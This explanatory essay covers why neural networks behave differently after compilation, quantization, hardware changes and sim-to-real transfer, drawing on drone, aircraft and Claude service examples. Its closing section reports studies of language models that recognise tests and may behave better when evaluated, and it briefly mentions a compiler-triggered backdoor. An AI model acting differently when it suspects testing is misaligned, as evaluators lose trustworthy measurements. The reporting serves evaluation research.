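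*Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of a building-damage detector for satellites became less accurate after it was converted to run on an NVIDIA board. The software compares pictures from before and after a disaster or armed conflict and marks the damaged buildings. The affected version, which was the most robust, first estimates how far the two pictures are out of line, then shifts one to match the other. It compiled, ran and produced detections on the board, but its detection score fell from 57.63% to 54.39%. The researchers had also stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, but that lowered the other versions' scores by less than 0.4 points, so they attribute the drop to the conversion. They suspect that the original and converted operations place their sampling points a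 fraction of a grid cell apart. They had not fixed the fault when they published.

A second board, a Xilinx Versal, could not run the shifting operation, so the team tried a substitute built from operations the board supports. With well-aligned pictures, the substitute scored 56.7% and the original method 57.8%. With pictures misaligned by 400 pixels, the substitute scored 29.2% and the original 49.4%. Someone who tested the substitute only on well-aligned pictures would conclude that it lowered the score by about one point.

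The compiler next fuses neighbouring operations, which means merging them into one. This saves time because the processor no longer has to write an intermediate result to memory and read it back. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example. The original network computes

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0.

The compiler works out the constants in advance and replaces the original formula with 0.1 × x + 0.2. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, but a computer rounds after every step and the compiled version has fewer steps, so their results can differ in the last digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, for instance, 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.19999999999999998 rather than 0.2.

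Finally, the compiler generates code for the particular chip and decides how to divide the work among its parallel units. Some software leaves part of this choice until the program starts, which at first misled Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*. They set a widely used program for running neural networks to use a faster set of routines, but it ran the standard ones without reporting an error. They had been comparing the standard code with itself, and found out only because they had recorded which routines ran.

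### Fewer bits per number

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, so the network needs less memory and usually runs faster. In the common 8-bit format, every weight has to be a whole number of steps of a fixed size. Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, give the standard formula. In its simplest form, without an offset, it is

q = round(x / s), and the network then uses s × q instead of x,

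where x is the original number, s is the step size, and q must lie between −128 and 127. If the largest weight in a layer is 2.54, a step of 0.02 covers the range. A weight of 1.234 becomes 62 steps, or 1.24, and a weight of 0.037 becomes 2 steps, or 0.04. Now suppose the layer also contains a single weight of 12.7. The step has to grow to 0.1, so 1.234 becomes 1.2 and 0.037 becomes zero. One unusual weight has made all the others less precise.

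The network's intermediate results need step sizes too, and their range depends on the input. In a process called calibration, engineers commonly run sample pictures through the network and set the steps from the resulting values. If they calibrate the drone's recogniser on overcast farmland, a bright desert scene may produce values above the calibrated range, and the chip will cut them to the same maximum. *AIPC* warns that accuracy can fall severely when the calibration data differ from the real input. According to Dhahri and Urban, chip makers' compilers also choose steps and cut-offs in different ways, which the makers often don't disclose, so the same trained network can be more accurate on one chip than on another.

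The loss in accuracy varies a lot. On the Android tablet, 8-bit storage lowered the accuracy of the smallest image classifier by 2.94 percentage points and that of four larger ones by at most 0.5. The YOLOv8 networks, which draw boxes around objects as the drone's recogniser does, lost more, between 6.1 and 7.5 points on the usual detection score, which counts both the label and the position of each box.

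Another method, which sets the rounding steps for intermediate results while the network runs, lowered the detectors' scores by at most 0.1 points. But it made the smallest classifier take 37 milliseconds per picture on the tablet's neural-network chip, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for the plain 8-bit build. Gherasim and García Sánchez explain that the chip cannot convert between number formats, so data has to move back and forth between it and the main processor. The more accurate build could therefore cause old frames to queue up again, as they do on a slow processor.

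One build of the smallest classifier also used 8-bit inputs and outputs. It classified only 0.08% of the pictures correctly, while random guessing among the 1,000 categories that such networks usually learn would get 0.1% right. At 0.51 milliseconds, it was also the fastest build of that network, so a test of speed alone would have ranked it first.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, compared storage formats for six small models that answer questions about pictures. Each format is the one that a particular device's software uses. These are the scores of four of the models on a test of illustrated science questions, out of 100:

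| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit (HQQ) | 4-bit (Q4_0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.05 | 78.68 | 62.96 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 73.77 | 64.01 | 56.72 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 85.28 | 77.49 | 80.07 |
| NEO1.5-2B | 96.23 | 95.29 | 95.49 |

The first model lost 19 points between the first format and the last, while the fourth lost less than one. The first model's scores also differed by almost 16 points between two formats with the same number of bits. On another test, which used real-world scenes, that model did worst in the 8-bit format, scoring 31.29 compared with 43.25 in the last format. Yang and colleagues did not include the unquantized models, so the figures show how much the choice of format affected scores but not how much quantization lowered them overall. An engineer could not predict the drone's accuracy from the number of bits and would have to measure it on the build that will fly.

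Many individual results can also change even when the average barely does. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran 500 photographs through two standard classifiers, and 8-bit storage changed the top label on 8.0% of them for one classifier and 6.8% for the other. Some of those changes may have corrected a mistake. With a smaller network, 2.7% of labels changed, mostly where the original network had been unsure. The original's average confidence was 0.42 on the pictures whose labels changed, compared with 0.83 on all the pictures.

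### Rounding and the order of addition

Even without quantization, two builds of the same network can give different results, because computers round and the order of additions affects the rounding. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million (10⁸), the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. As a result,

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1, but

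10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0.

In the second line, −10⁸ + 1 should be −99,999,999, but the computer rounds it back to −10⁸.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the hardware affects the order in which they are added. Suppose the list is 10⁸, 1, −10⁸, 1, whose true sum is 2. A processor with one core might add from left to right and get 1. If two cores each add half of the list and then combine their totals, the answer is 0. If one core takes the first and third numbers and the other takes the second and fourth, the answer is 2. All three processors are working correctly. The numbers in a real network are usually much closer in size, so the rounding errors are far smaller, but they still depend on the order of addition.

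Whole-number arithmetic doesn't have this problem as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that their 8-bit networks gave bit-for-bit identical outputs on different generations of ARM processor. Quantization can therefore make a network less faithful to the original but more consistent across devices.

The exception they describe affects desktop testing. Some Intel-compatible (x86) processors use an instruction that adds two products and stores the total in 16 bits, where the largest value is 32,767, the same limit that Ariane 5's software exceeded. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the processor stores 32,767 without reporting an error. ARM's instructions use more bits and keep the full total. If the drone has an ARM chip, testing the same 8-bit model file on such a laptop could produce errors that the drone never makes,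 or by chance hide errors that it does make. Newer x86 processors have an instruction that avoids this problem.

### Equal scores and equal decisions

A recogniser calculates a score for each possible label and reports the label with the highest score. Suppose it scores an object on the workstation at 0.4500004 for "tractor" and 0.4500001 for "troop carrier". On the drone, rounding moves each score by 0.0000002, to 0.4500002 and 0.4500003, and the label changes to "troop carrier". The same rounding would not change the label if the scores were 0.9 and 0.05. A label can change only if the combined change in the top two scores is larger than the gap between them.

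Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish three meanings of the claim that a compiled model is equivalent to the original:

- Semantic equivalence: both versions give exactly the same scores for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: both versions choose the same label for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
- Observable decision equivalence: both versions choose the same label for every input in a finite sample.

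Testers can run the two versions of the model on only a sample of pictures, because there are far too many possible pictures to try. Even if the versions agree on the whole sample, they may disagree on other pictures, so the test does not establish decision equivalence.

In one study, researchers compiled three image classifiers with three well-known compilers, for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. For each of the 18 combinations of model, compiler and processor, they compared the compiled version with the original on 100 randomly chosen test images. The largest difference in scores ranged from about a trillionth to a millionth, so no compiled model was semantically equivalent to its original, though each gave every test image the same label as the original did.

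A hundred images is a small sample. A compiled model that changed 2% of labels would still have a 13% chance of showing no changes in the test (0.98¹⁰⁰). In a later experiment on full test sets, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary models kept the same label on 99.94% to 100% of images, so up to six labels changed in a set of 10,000.

Chen and colleagues then searched for inputs that would change the decision. They compiled the 100 most-downloaded image models on the website Hugging Face without modifying them, and used an optimisation method to adjust pictures until a model's top two scores were almost equal. For 31 of the models, they found inputs that got one label before compilation and another afterwards. Because these pictures were artificial, the result does not show how many models would fail on ordinary photographs. The search may also have missed such inputs for the other 69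 models. They also showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally until somebody compiles it.

For the drone, accidental flips of this kind are usually harmless. Suppose rounding moves each score by at most 0.0000002, and the top two scores are within 0.01 of each other in one frame out of a hundred, with those gaps spread evenly. A flip requires a gap below 0.0000004, which would occur in one frame out of 2.5 million. At 30 frames a second, the drone would mislabel at most about one frame a day for this reason, and the next frame would probably correct it. A change of several per cent from quantization deserves much more attention.

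But some software depends on the exact scores. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a 32-bit network on one chip with two sets of routines. The outputs differed on all 1,000 pictures, but the labels stayed the same. They point out that audit logs and anomaly detectors would still register the difference. If the drone's maker checked for tampering by comparing a hash of the scores with one from the workstation, the check could fail on every frame even if no one had tampered with the drone.

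### Language models on different processors

Rounding has larger effects on language models than on a recogniser that handles each frame separately, which can recover from a flipped label at once. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses all the earlier ones to choose the next, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. People often expect a model to give the same answer every time under greedy decoding, a setting that makes it always choose the token with the highest score.

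Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this expectation on four models with seven or eight billion weights. They used greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The models mostly gave different answers in different settings when they calculated in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 keeps so few digits that it stores 1.00012 as 1. In one setting, a model gave "know" a 49.75% probability as the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the sentence continued differently.

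One reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps, was tested on 500 mathematics problems. More than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in 32-bit calculation. On a harder test of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 settings was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit. Each problem on that test is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers are enough to produce the 9-point deviation. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about 1 point, so most of the divergent answers must have reached an equally good result through different steps.

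Batch size can change a model's answer because graphics processors add numbers in a different order for different amounts of work, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the answer to one prompt run alone with the answers from four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight, the answer diverged at the 58th token, and in the other three it matched. This shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), changing only the batch altered 2.3% of the answers on one simple task, adding two-digit numbers.

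A lone tester on an isolated network would normally run the model with a batch size of one. Once hundreds of people share the model on a classified network, it will run at batch sizes the tester never tried.

The number format can change an answer even on the same processor. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du (2026) compared BF16 with another 16-bit format and found that whether a token changed depended mainly on how close the top two scores were, while the errors accumulated over 22 layers did not predict it. Recalculating the last step in 32 bits whenever the scores were close made considerably more answers match exactly, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. Calculating everything in 32 bits works better, though Yuan and colleagues note that it doubles memory use and running time.

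The software used to run the model can matter too. *Grounded Inference* (2026) cites a comparison in which benchmark scores for the same model on identical hardware differed by up to 16.6 percentage points. With a gap that large, engineers should check for different default settings or a fault before they blame rounding. On small devices, the cause of a mismatch can be hard to find. In *AS²D* (2026), a study of audio models on phones, 5 of 40 calibration runs on one phone failed to match the expected output exactly, and the researchers could not say why.

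These differences often do no harm on average. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) found that changes in batch shape occasionally flipped a token but did not systematically change the quality of the answers. Testers can also measure the effect and allow for it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) repeated 388 measurements in separate runs and got the same result for 385. It then drew no conclusion from any difference smaller than 0.77%, the rate at which the runs disagreed.

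An average is less reassuring if another program acts on each answer. Two summaries of a patrol report can differ in wording and be equally useful to an officer. But if an AI agent is choosing whether to send a drone north or east, a flipped token changes where the drone goes. Flipped tokens also make accidents harder to investigate. Engineers who replay the agent's exact input on a lightly loaded test server may see it choose north every time and wrongly conclude that the logs are at fault.

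### A compiler fault in a commercial service

A rounding flip replaces the best-scoring option with one that scored almost as well, but a compiler fault can discard the best option even when no other option scores close to it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a fault in its commercial Claude service. The fault did not involve a military system, and it appeared after a software update, not when Anthropic first moved the models to new hardware.

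Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, which are processors designed for neural networks. The models are too large for one chip, so many chips each calculate part of the list of token probabilities, and their results are then combined to find the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU version occasionally dropped that token under greedy decoding, and its engineers added a workaround.

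They later traced that problem to mixed number formats. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs 32-bit operations faster. Two operations that should have picked the same top token then compared differently rounded numbers, so their results sometimes differed and the top token was dropped from the list. The compiler was working as designed, since a setting that allows this extra precision is on by default.

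In late August 2025, Anthropic released code that corrected the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the service used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, where they would hardly matter. As compiled for the TPU, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

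The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test on a workstation would have missed the fault. It also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and turning on debugging tools to look for it could make it vanish. A prompt might fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed it might have affected two other models. It could not reproduce the fault on one of those, Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

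Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some answers, and tries the change on a small group. None of this caught the fault. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and because the evaluations were too noisy.

If, for example, a model picks a wrong token once in 10,000 and its answers are 500 tokens long, about one answer in 20 contains an error. If it recovers from nine out of ten errors, its score falls by only half a percentage point. On a test of 500 questions with an expected score of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice the fall. But the one answer in 200 that stays wrong might reverse the meaning of a report, for instance by omitting the word "not".

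Two other faults at the same time made the search harder. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained of different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved some additional operations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

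Complaints from users had prompted the investigation, and Anthropic asked them to keep reporting problems.

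## How learned systems come to depend on the test environment

Compilers and number formats change a network after training, but training itself can also tie a network to its test environment. It strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that works only in that environment. Unlike a hand-written autopilot, which stays the same however faulty the simulator is, a network trained in a faulty simulator adapts to the faults and then scores well in any test that shares them.

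### Habits that work only in simulation

Many such systems learn by reinforcement, as network-defence agents do. This process does not distinguish facts about the world from shortcuts in the simulator's code. In their review *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a neural network may do very well in simulation simply by exploiting modelling inaccuracies. Moving such a network to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone nearby.

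In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) report a clear case of this dependence in a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point in a room full of cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room in three dimensions to build a simulated copy. Nine trained networks each made the same 45 runs in the copy and in the room. The real runs took about 40 hours.

With simulator settings close to those used in a public competition, nearly all the networks reached the goal almost every time. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean that real success rises exactly in step with simulated success, and one near 0 would mean that the simulated figure is no guide to real success.

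The main cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, instead of stopping. Many simulators work this way because it makes steering smoother for a human player. The networks had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, but the real robot has bump sensors and stops when it touches something. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so some measured routes passed through walls and came out shorter than the best possible route.

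Switching off the sliding raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of networks in the wrong order, down from 9. Kadian and colleagues chose the new settings using the same nine networks and the same room, so the correlation would probably be lower with other networks or in other rooms.

An inflated score did not always belong to a bad network. One network that used only a colour camera had trained with sliding switched on. Its route score fell from 0.80 in the competition settings to 0.61 on the real robot, but two colour-camera networks trained without sliding managed only 0.33 and 0.44 there. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap,

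G = |score in simulation − score in reality|,

which for this network is 0.19. A simulator can be wrong in many ways that don't affect a particular network's score, and the performance gap measures only the errors that do.

Other standard tests have predicted real performance even less well. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results on four tasks for robot arms and fingers. The correlation between real results and scores on a standard simulated benchmark was −0.475, so methods that scored higher in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation was 0.895 when the simulations were built to match the real experiments.

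The simulator's scoring rule can be wrong, as well as its physics. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that earns credit for pushing a part to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Suppose the simulator gives the reconnaissance drone a point for every second that the truck is in the picture. The drone can score highest by climbing until the picture covers the whole district, but at that height its operator cannot tell a truck from a bus.

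Simulated people are another weakness. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually reduce people to simple agents with set movements, which a network may exploit. If simulated drivers ignore the drone, it may learn to fly 30 metres behind a truck, where the view is best. A real driver would hear it and turn off the road to hide under trees.

### Randomising the simulator

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers give each training run different settings, such as lighting, surface textures, the drone's weight, the delay before a command takes effect and the amount of sensor noise. Behaviour that depends on one exact setting then no longer works reliably, so the network has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. Aljalbout and colleagues say the method contributed to some of the field's best results, including walking robots and a drone that raced at champion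 level.

The Department of Defense recommends using software to vary conditions in testing as well as in training. The software changes the surroundings, such as weather and terrain, and the machine itself, for example by limiting its actuators (the parts that move its controls). This produces far more situations than people could write by hand. The department also warns that a biased choice of settings can skew the results, and that choosing realistic ranges takes expert knowledge.

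Randomisation varies only what the simulator contains. If every simulated robot slides along walls, changing the wallpaper and lighting will not discourage sliding. Randomisation can also combine settings at unrealistic rates. If low sun and thick dust each occur in 5% of runs and the software draws them independently, they occur together in only one run in 400. On a dirt road in the late afternoon, the drone might face both for an hour.

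A wide range has a cost too. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained a controller to swing up a pendulum whose mass and length it did not know. A second simulator with hidden settings played the part of the real pendulum, which had twice the mass and one and a half times the length that an engineer would have assumed. The scores are penalties, so a number closer to zero is better:

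| How the researchers set the training simulator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed mass and length, no measurements | −771 |
| Random values from the whole plausible range | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 measured runs | −337 |

Training across the plausible range of masses and lengths hardly helped, even though the range included the true values. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a single controller trained for every possible pendulum is mediocre on any one of them. Once they had measurements, they found that adding random variation around the estimate made the result worse.

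Rizvi and Tomar's experiment favoured measurement because only two numbers were unknown and the training simulator used exactly the right equations. A real drone also has friction, worn parts and delays that its simulator may leave out, and estimating mass or length will not correct for those. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be worth more in such cases. It helped in their experiment when they moved the true values further from the assumed ones and took no measurements. A sensible approach is for engineers to measure what they can, then randomise the rest.

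Making the simulator more detailed does not always help either. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which less detailed simulation led to better navigation in the real world. Kadian and colleagues added random errors to the simulated robot's movements, because real wheels are imprecise, but the simulator predicted reality best without them. They suspect that the simulated errors did not match the robot's real ones.

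If the drone's maker trains it in randomised worlds and then tests it in new worlds from the same program, the test omits whatever the training omitted. The Department of Defense recommends that evaluators use government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer's goals. A second simulator has its own faults, but a habit that exploits the first one's faults is unlikely to work in both. Changing simulators can reveal a large drop in performance, as it did for the network-attack agent whose success rate roughly halved in a second simulator.

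### A learned interceptor in real flight

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small aircraft meant to bring down long-range attack drones of the Shahed type. A detector finds the target in the camera image, and a neural network trained in simulation then sets the throttle and moves the control surfaces, bypassing the usual autopilot. It is a research aircraft, not a weapon in service, but the paper gives an unusually full account of the designers' precautions.

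They first made three flights to measure how the airframe behaves, and used the results in the simulator. They also gave the simulated detector realistic faults. It sometimes draws its box too small for about a second at a time, for example around the target's body without the wings. It reports what it sees late. It also loses the target in bursts, much as a real radio link loses messages. The fraction of the time that it sees the target is

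P = 0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−d/150),

where d is the distance in metres. That is 40% at 150 metres and 18% at 300. Training made these faults gradually worse.

The designers did not try to simulate what happens after the wings stall, or lose lift because the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high. They penalised the network for approaching a stall, which kept it away from conditions the simulator could not reproduce.

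The interceptor succeeded against manoeuvring targets in real flight, but conditions differed from training in two ways. In early flights, data reached the network much less often than in the simulator, which was a fault in the integration, not in what the network had learned. The second difference came from the training design. A simulated run ended as soon as the interceptor hit the target, missed it or lost sight of it for four seconds. A real aircraft keeps flying after these events, so the network had to steer in situations it had never practised.

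Van Hamersveld and colleagues also report that the network beat two conventional guidance methods under most conditions, but they made that comparison only in simulation. The flights show that the network can intercept a target, but not whether it does so better than the older methods.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. A safety pilot on board can take back control. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2022, agents from four developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew the X-62A.

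In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He considered such differences normal and a reason to test in flight. DARPA did not describe them, so the public record does not show whether they came from the agents, from how engineers had connected the agents to the aircraft, or from the aircraft itself. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which flew its own agents in the same test series, also considered live tests necessary to check how far the simulator differed from real flight.

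The air, the engine and the forces on the airframe were real in these flights, but the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The X-62A can also stand in for another aircraft, such as the MQ-20 drone, because engineers can program how it handles.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. This is the best public measure of how much had to change. The total does not separate corrections of simulator errors from new functions, or changes to the agents from changes to the surrounding software, but it does show that the software was far from finished when it moved from simulation to flight.

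In 2023, the agents fought mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents stayed within safe limits on those flights. Kohler does not report who won, so readers cannot compare the fights with the agents' record in simulation.

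The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) relays Lockheed Martin's account of a newer project, which tested the company's agents for evading missiles. The agents trained on billions of simulated missions, moved to a detailed F-16 simulator and then flew more than 100 test points (individual planned conditions or manoeuvres). Students at the Air Force's test pilot school gave feedback, and Lockheed's engineers corrected the software and reloaded it within hours. The article mentions no real missile, so the threat was presumably simulated during the flights too.

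Lockheed described the result as "robust sim-to-real transfer" but gave no success rate for either setting. The company also used what it saw in flight to correct its simulator. If engineers then retrained an agent between flights, its later success partly reflects the earlier flights and is weaker evidence that the original simulation was accurate. The Aviationist could not establish whether the team had done this. Each retrained agent is also a new network that has not been tested in flight when engineers load it.

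To address this problem, the students evaluated one of the project's tools, monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. The Air Force already makes a similar comparison for aircraft. Cloys's *Modeling and simulation allows weapon system to be explored in extreme* reports that engineers in the F-22's control room can compare the aircraft's response with a model's prediction while the pilot is still performing the manoeuvre, and stop the test if the difference grows. This shows whether the aircraft moves as expected, but to judge an agent, testers would also need to know whether it chose the right manoeuvre.

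*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the X-62A's test process as slow, with software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests before each live flight. Cloys reports that an Air Force squadron at Eglin is building a digital environment for both training and evaluating AI agents. Such a facility would save time, but the evaluators would have to keep some of its scenarios and opponents out of training, because agents could otherwise learn the specifics of the test.

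### Weather, dirt and new software

A recogniser trained on real photographs can also depend on its test set, because the set covers only certain seasons, places and cameras. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in those conditions. Dirt on a sensor or a slow change in the landscape can gradually lower accuracy, and an update to the sensor's software can alter the images enough to affect accuracy. These are general warnings, not measurements of a named weapon.

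The mixture of conditions in the test set can hide the loss. Suppose the drone's recogniser identifies 95% of vehicles on clear ground and 50% on snow. If 2% of the test pictures show snow, its overall score is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1%.

For a unit that meets snow 60% of the time, the same recogniser will score 68%, even though it runs exactly as it did in the test. The cause here is the model. If a software update had changed the camera's colours instead, the cause would be integration, but the operator would see the same missed trucks. The drone may also fail to warn anyone, because AI models cannot reliably tell when an image is unlike those they learned from.

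*Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications*, another chapter of the same National Academies study (2023), concluded that testing AI in controlled environments yields "over-optimistic evaluations" and that testing it in the open may put bystanders at risk. It added that existing theory could not reliably predict how well a learned model would perform in a new environment.

Flight tests have since been part of the response. The X-62A carries safety pilots, which is one way to test a learned system in real air without leaving it in sole control. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and lists overreliance on simulation among the method's risks. It tells testers to compare simulated results with physical tests and to keep the models up to date. But DARPA, Kohler and The Aviationist do not give both a simulator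 score and a flight score for the same agent, so we cannot tell from their accounts how over-optimistic the simulated results were.

### Language models that recognise a test

A language model may infer from its input text that it is being tested, and may then behave differently, whereas a robot that slides along walls does not detect that it is in a simulator. The test result then accurately describes only how the model behaves when it infers that it is being tested. All measurements of this effect so far come from commercial models, not military systems.

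The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a 2025 study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The leading models did nearly as well as people, especially on tasks where an AI agent uses tools. They also tended to overestimate the likelihood that a conversation was a test.

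AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by Apollo Research, found that in 48% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoned about how testers would grade it, and in 14% it showed awareness that the test concerned its alignment. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in such tests than in actual use.

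Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full figures from three families of extreme scenarios. Anthropic omitted them because the model had recognised all three as tests, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

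Outside testers had the same difficulty in 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the model's awareness of tests as a reason Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

These percentages count only what a model writes down, so a lower number is hard to interpret. Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or might be equally aware but show it less. Figures for different companies' models also can't be compared, because each set of tests contains different scenarios.

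Researchers can check whether a model suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't write this down, by examining its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview and, according to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. The effect on its behaviour had so far been modest.

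Tests can be misleading even for a model that seldom misbehaves. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 14% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.86%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.1%, and 1,000 runs will have a 37% chance of showing no violations. Tests are probably least reliable for the most dangerous situations, since testers can rarely stage them convincingly. In September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

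A test on an isolated network may be especially easy for a language model to recognise, because outside websites don't load, the other users follow a script, and the news stops on the day the files were copied. Adding irregular traffic and untidy mailboxes makes the test more realistic for the software and also gives the model fewer clues.

In service, a model could make the opposite mistake and treat a real order as part of a drill. Like a test network, a working classified network may have no internet access, few users and old news, and models already tend to mistake real situations for tests. Claude models did so in the 2026 incidents after testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a model on a military network could do so without being told that.

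## How to find the faults that emulators miss

Suppose the reconnaissance drone's maker runs the deployed build on an emulator thousands of times without a failure. How reassuring this is depends on p, the chance that the drone had a serious fault before testing began, and v, the chance that the emulator can show such a fault at all. The emulator cannot show a fault that appears only when the chip is hot, for example.

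Take p = 0.2 and v = 0.6, and imagine 1,000 drone designs. Of these, 200 have a serious fault. The emulator can show 120 of the faults and cannot show the other 80. With unlimited runs, testers catch all 120, which leaves 880 designs with a clean record, and 80 of those are faulty. The general formula for the chance that a fault remains is

p(1 − v) / (1 − pv) = 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%.

The numerator is the share of designs with a fault the emulator cannot show, and the denominator is the share that pass. The formula omits the number of runs because it assumes an unlimited number. If each run has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a fault that the emulator can show, 100 clean runs lower the chance of a remaining fault from 20% to about 13%, and 500 lower it to 9.2%. A million more would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raising v, the share of faults the emulator can show,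 to 0.9 would lower the formula's result to 2.4%. Search teams use the same formula for shipwrecks, where repeated sonar sweeps cannot find a wreck in a trench that the sonar doesn't reach.

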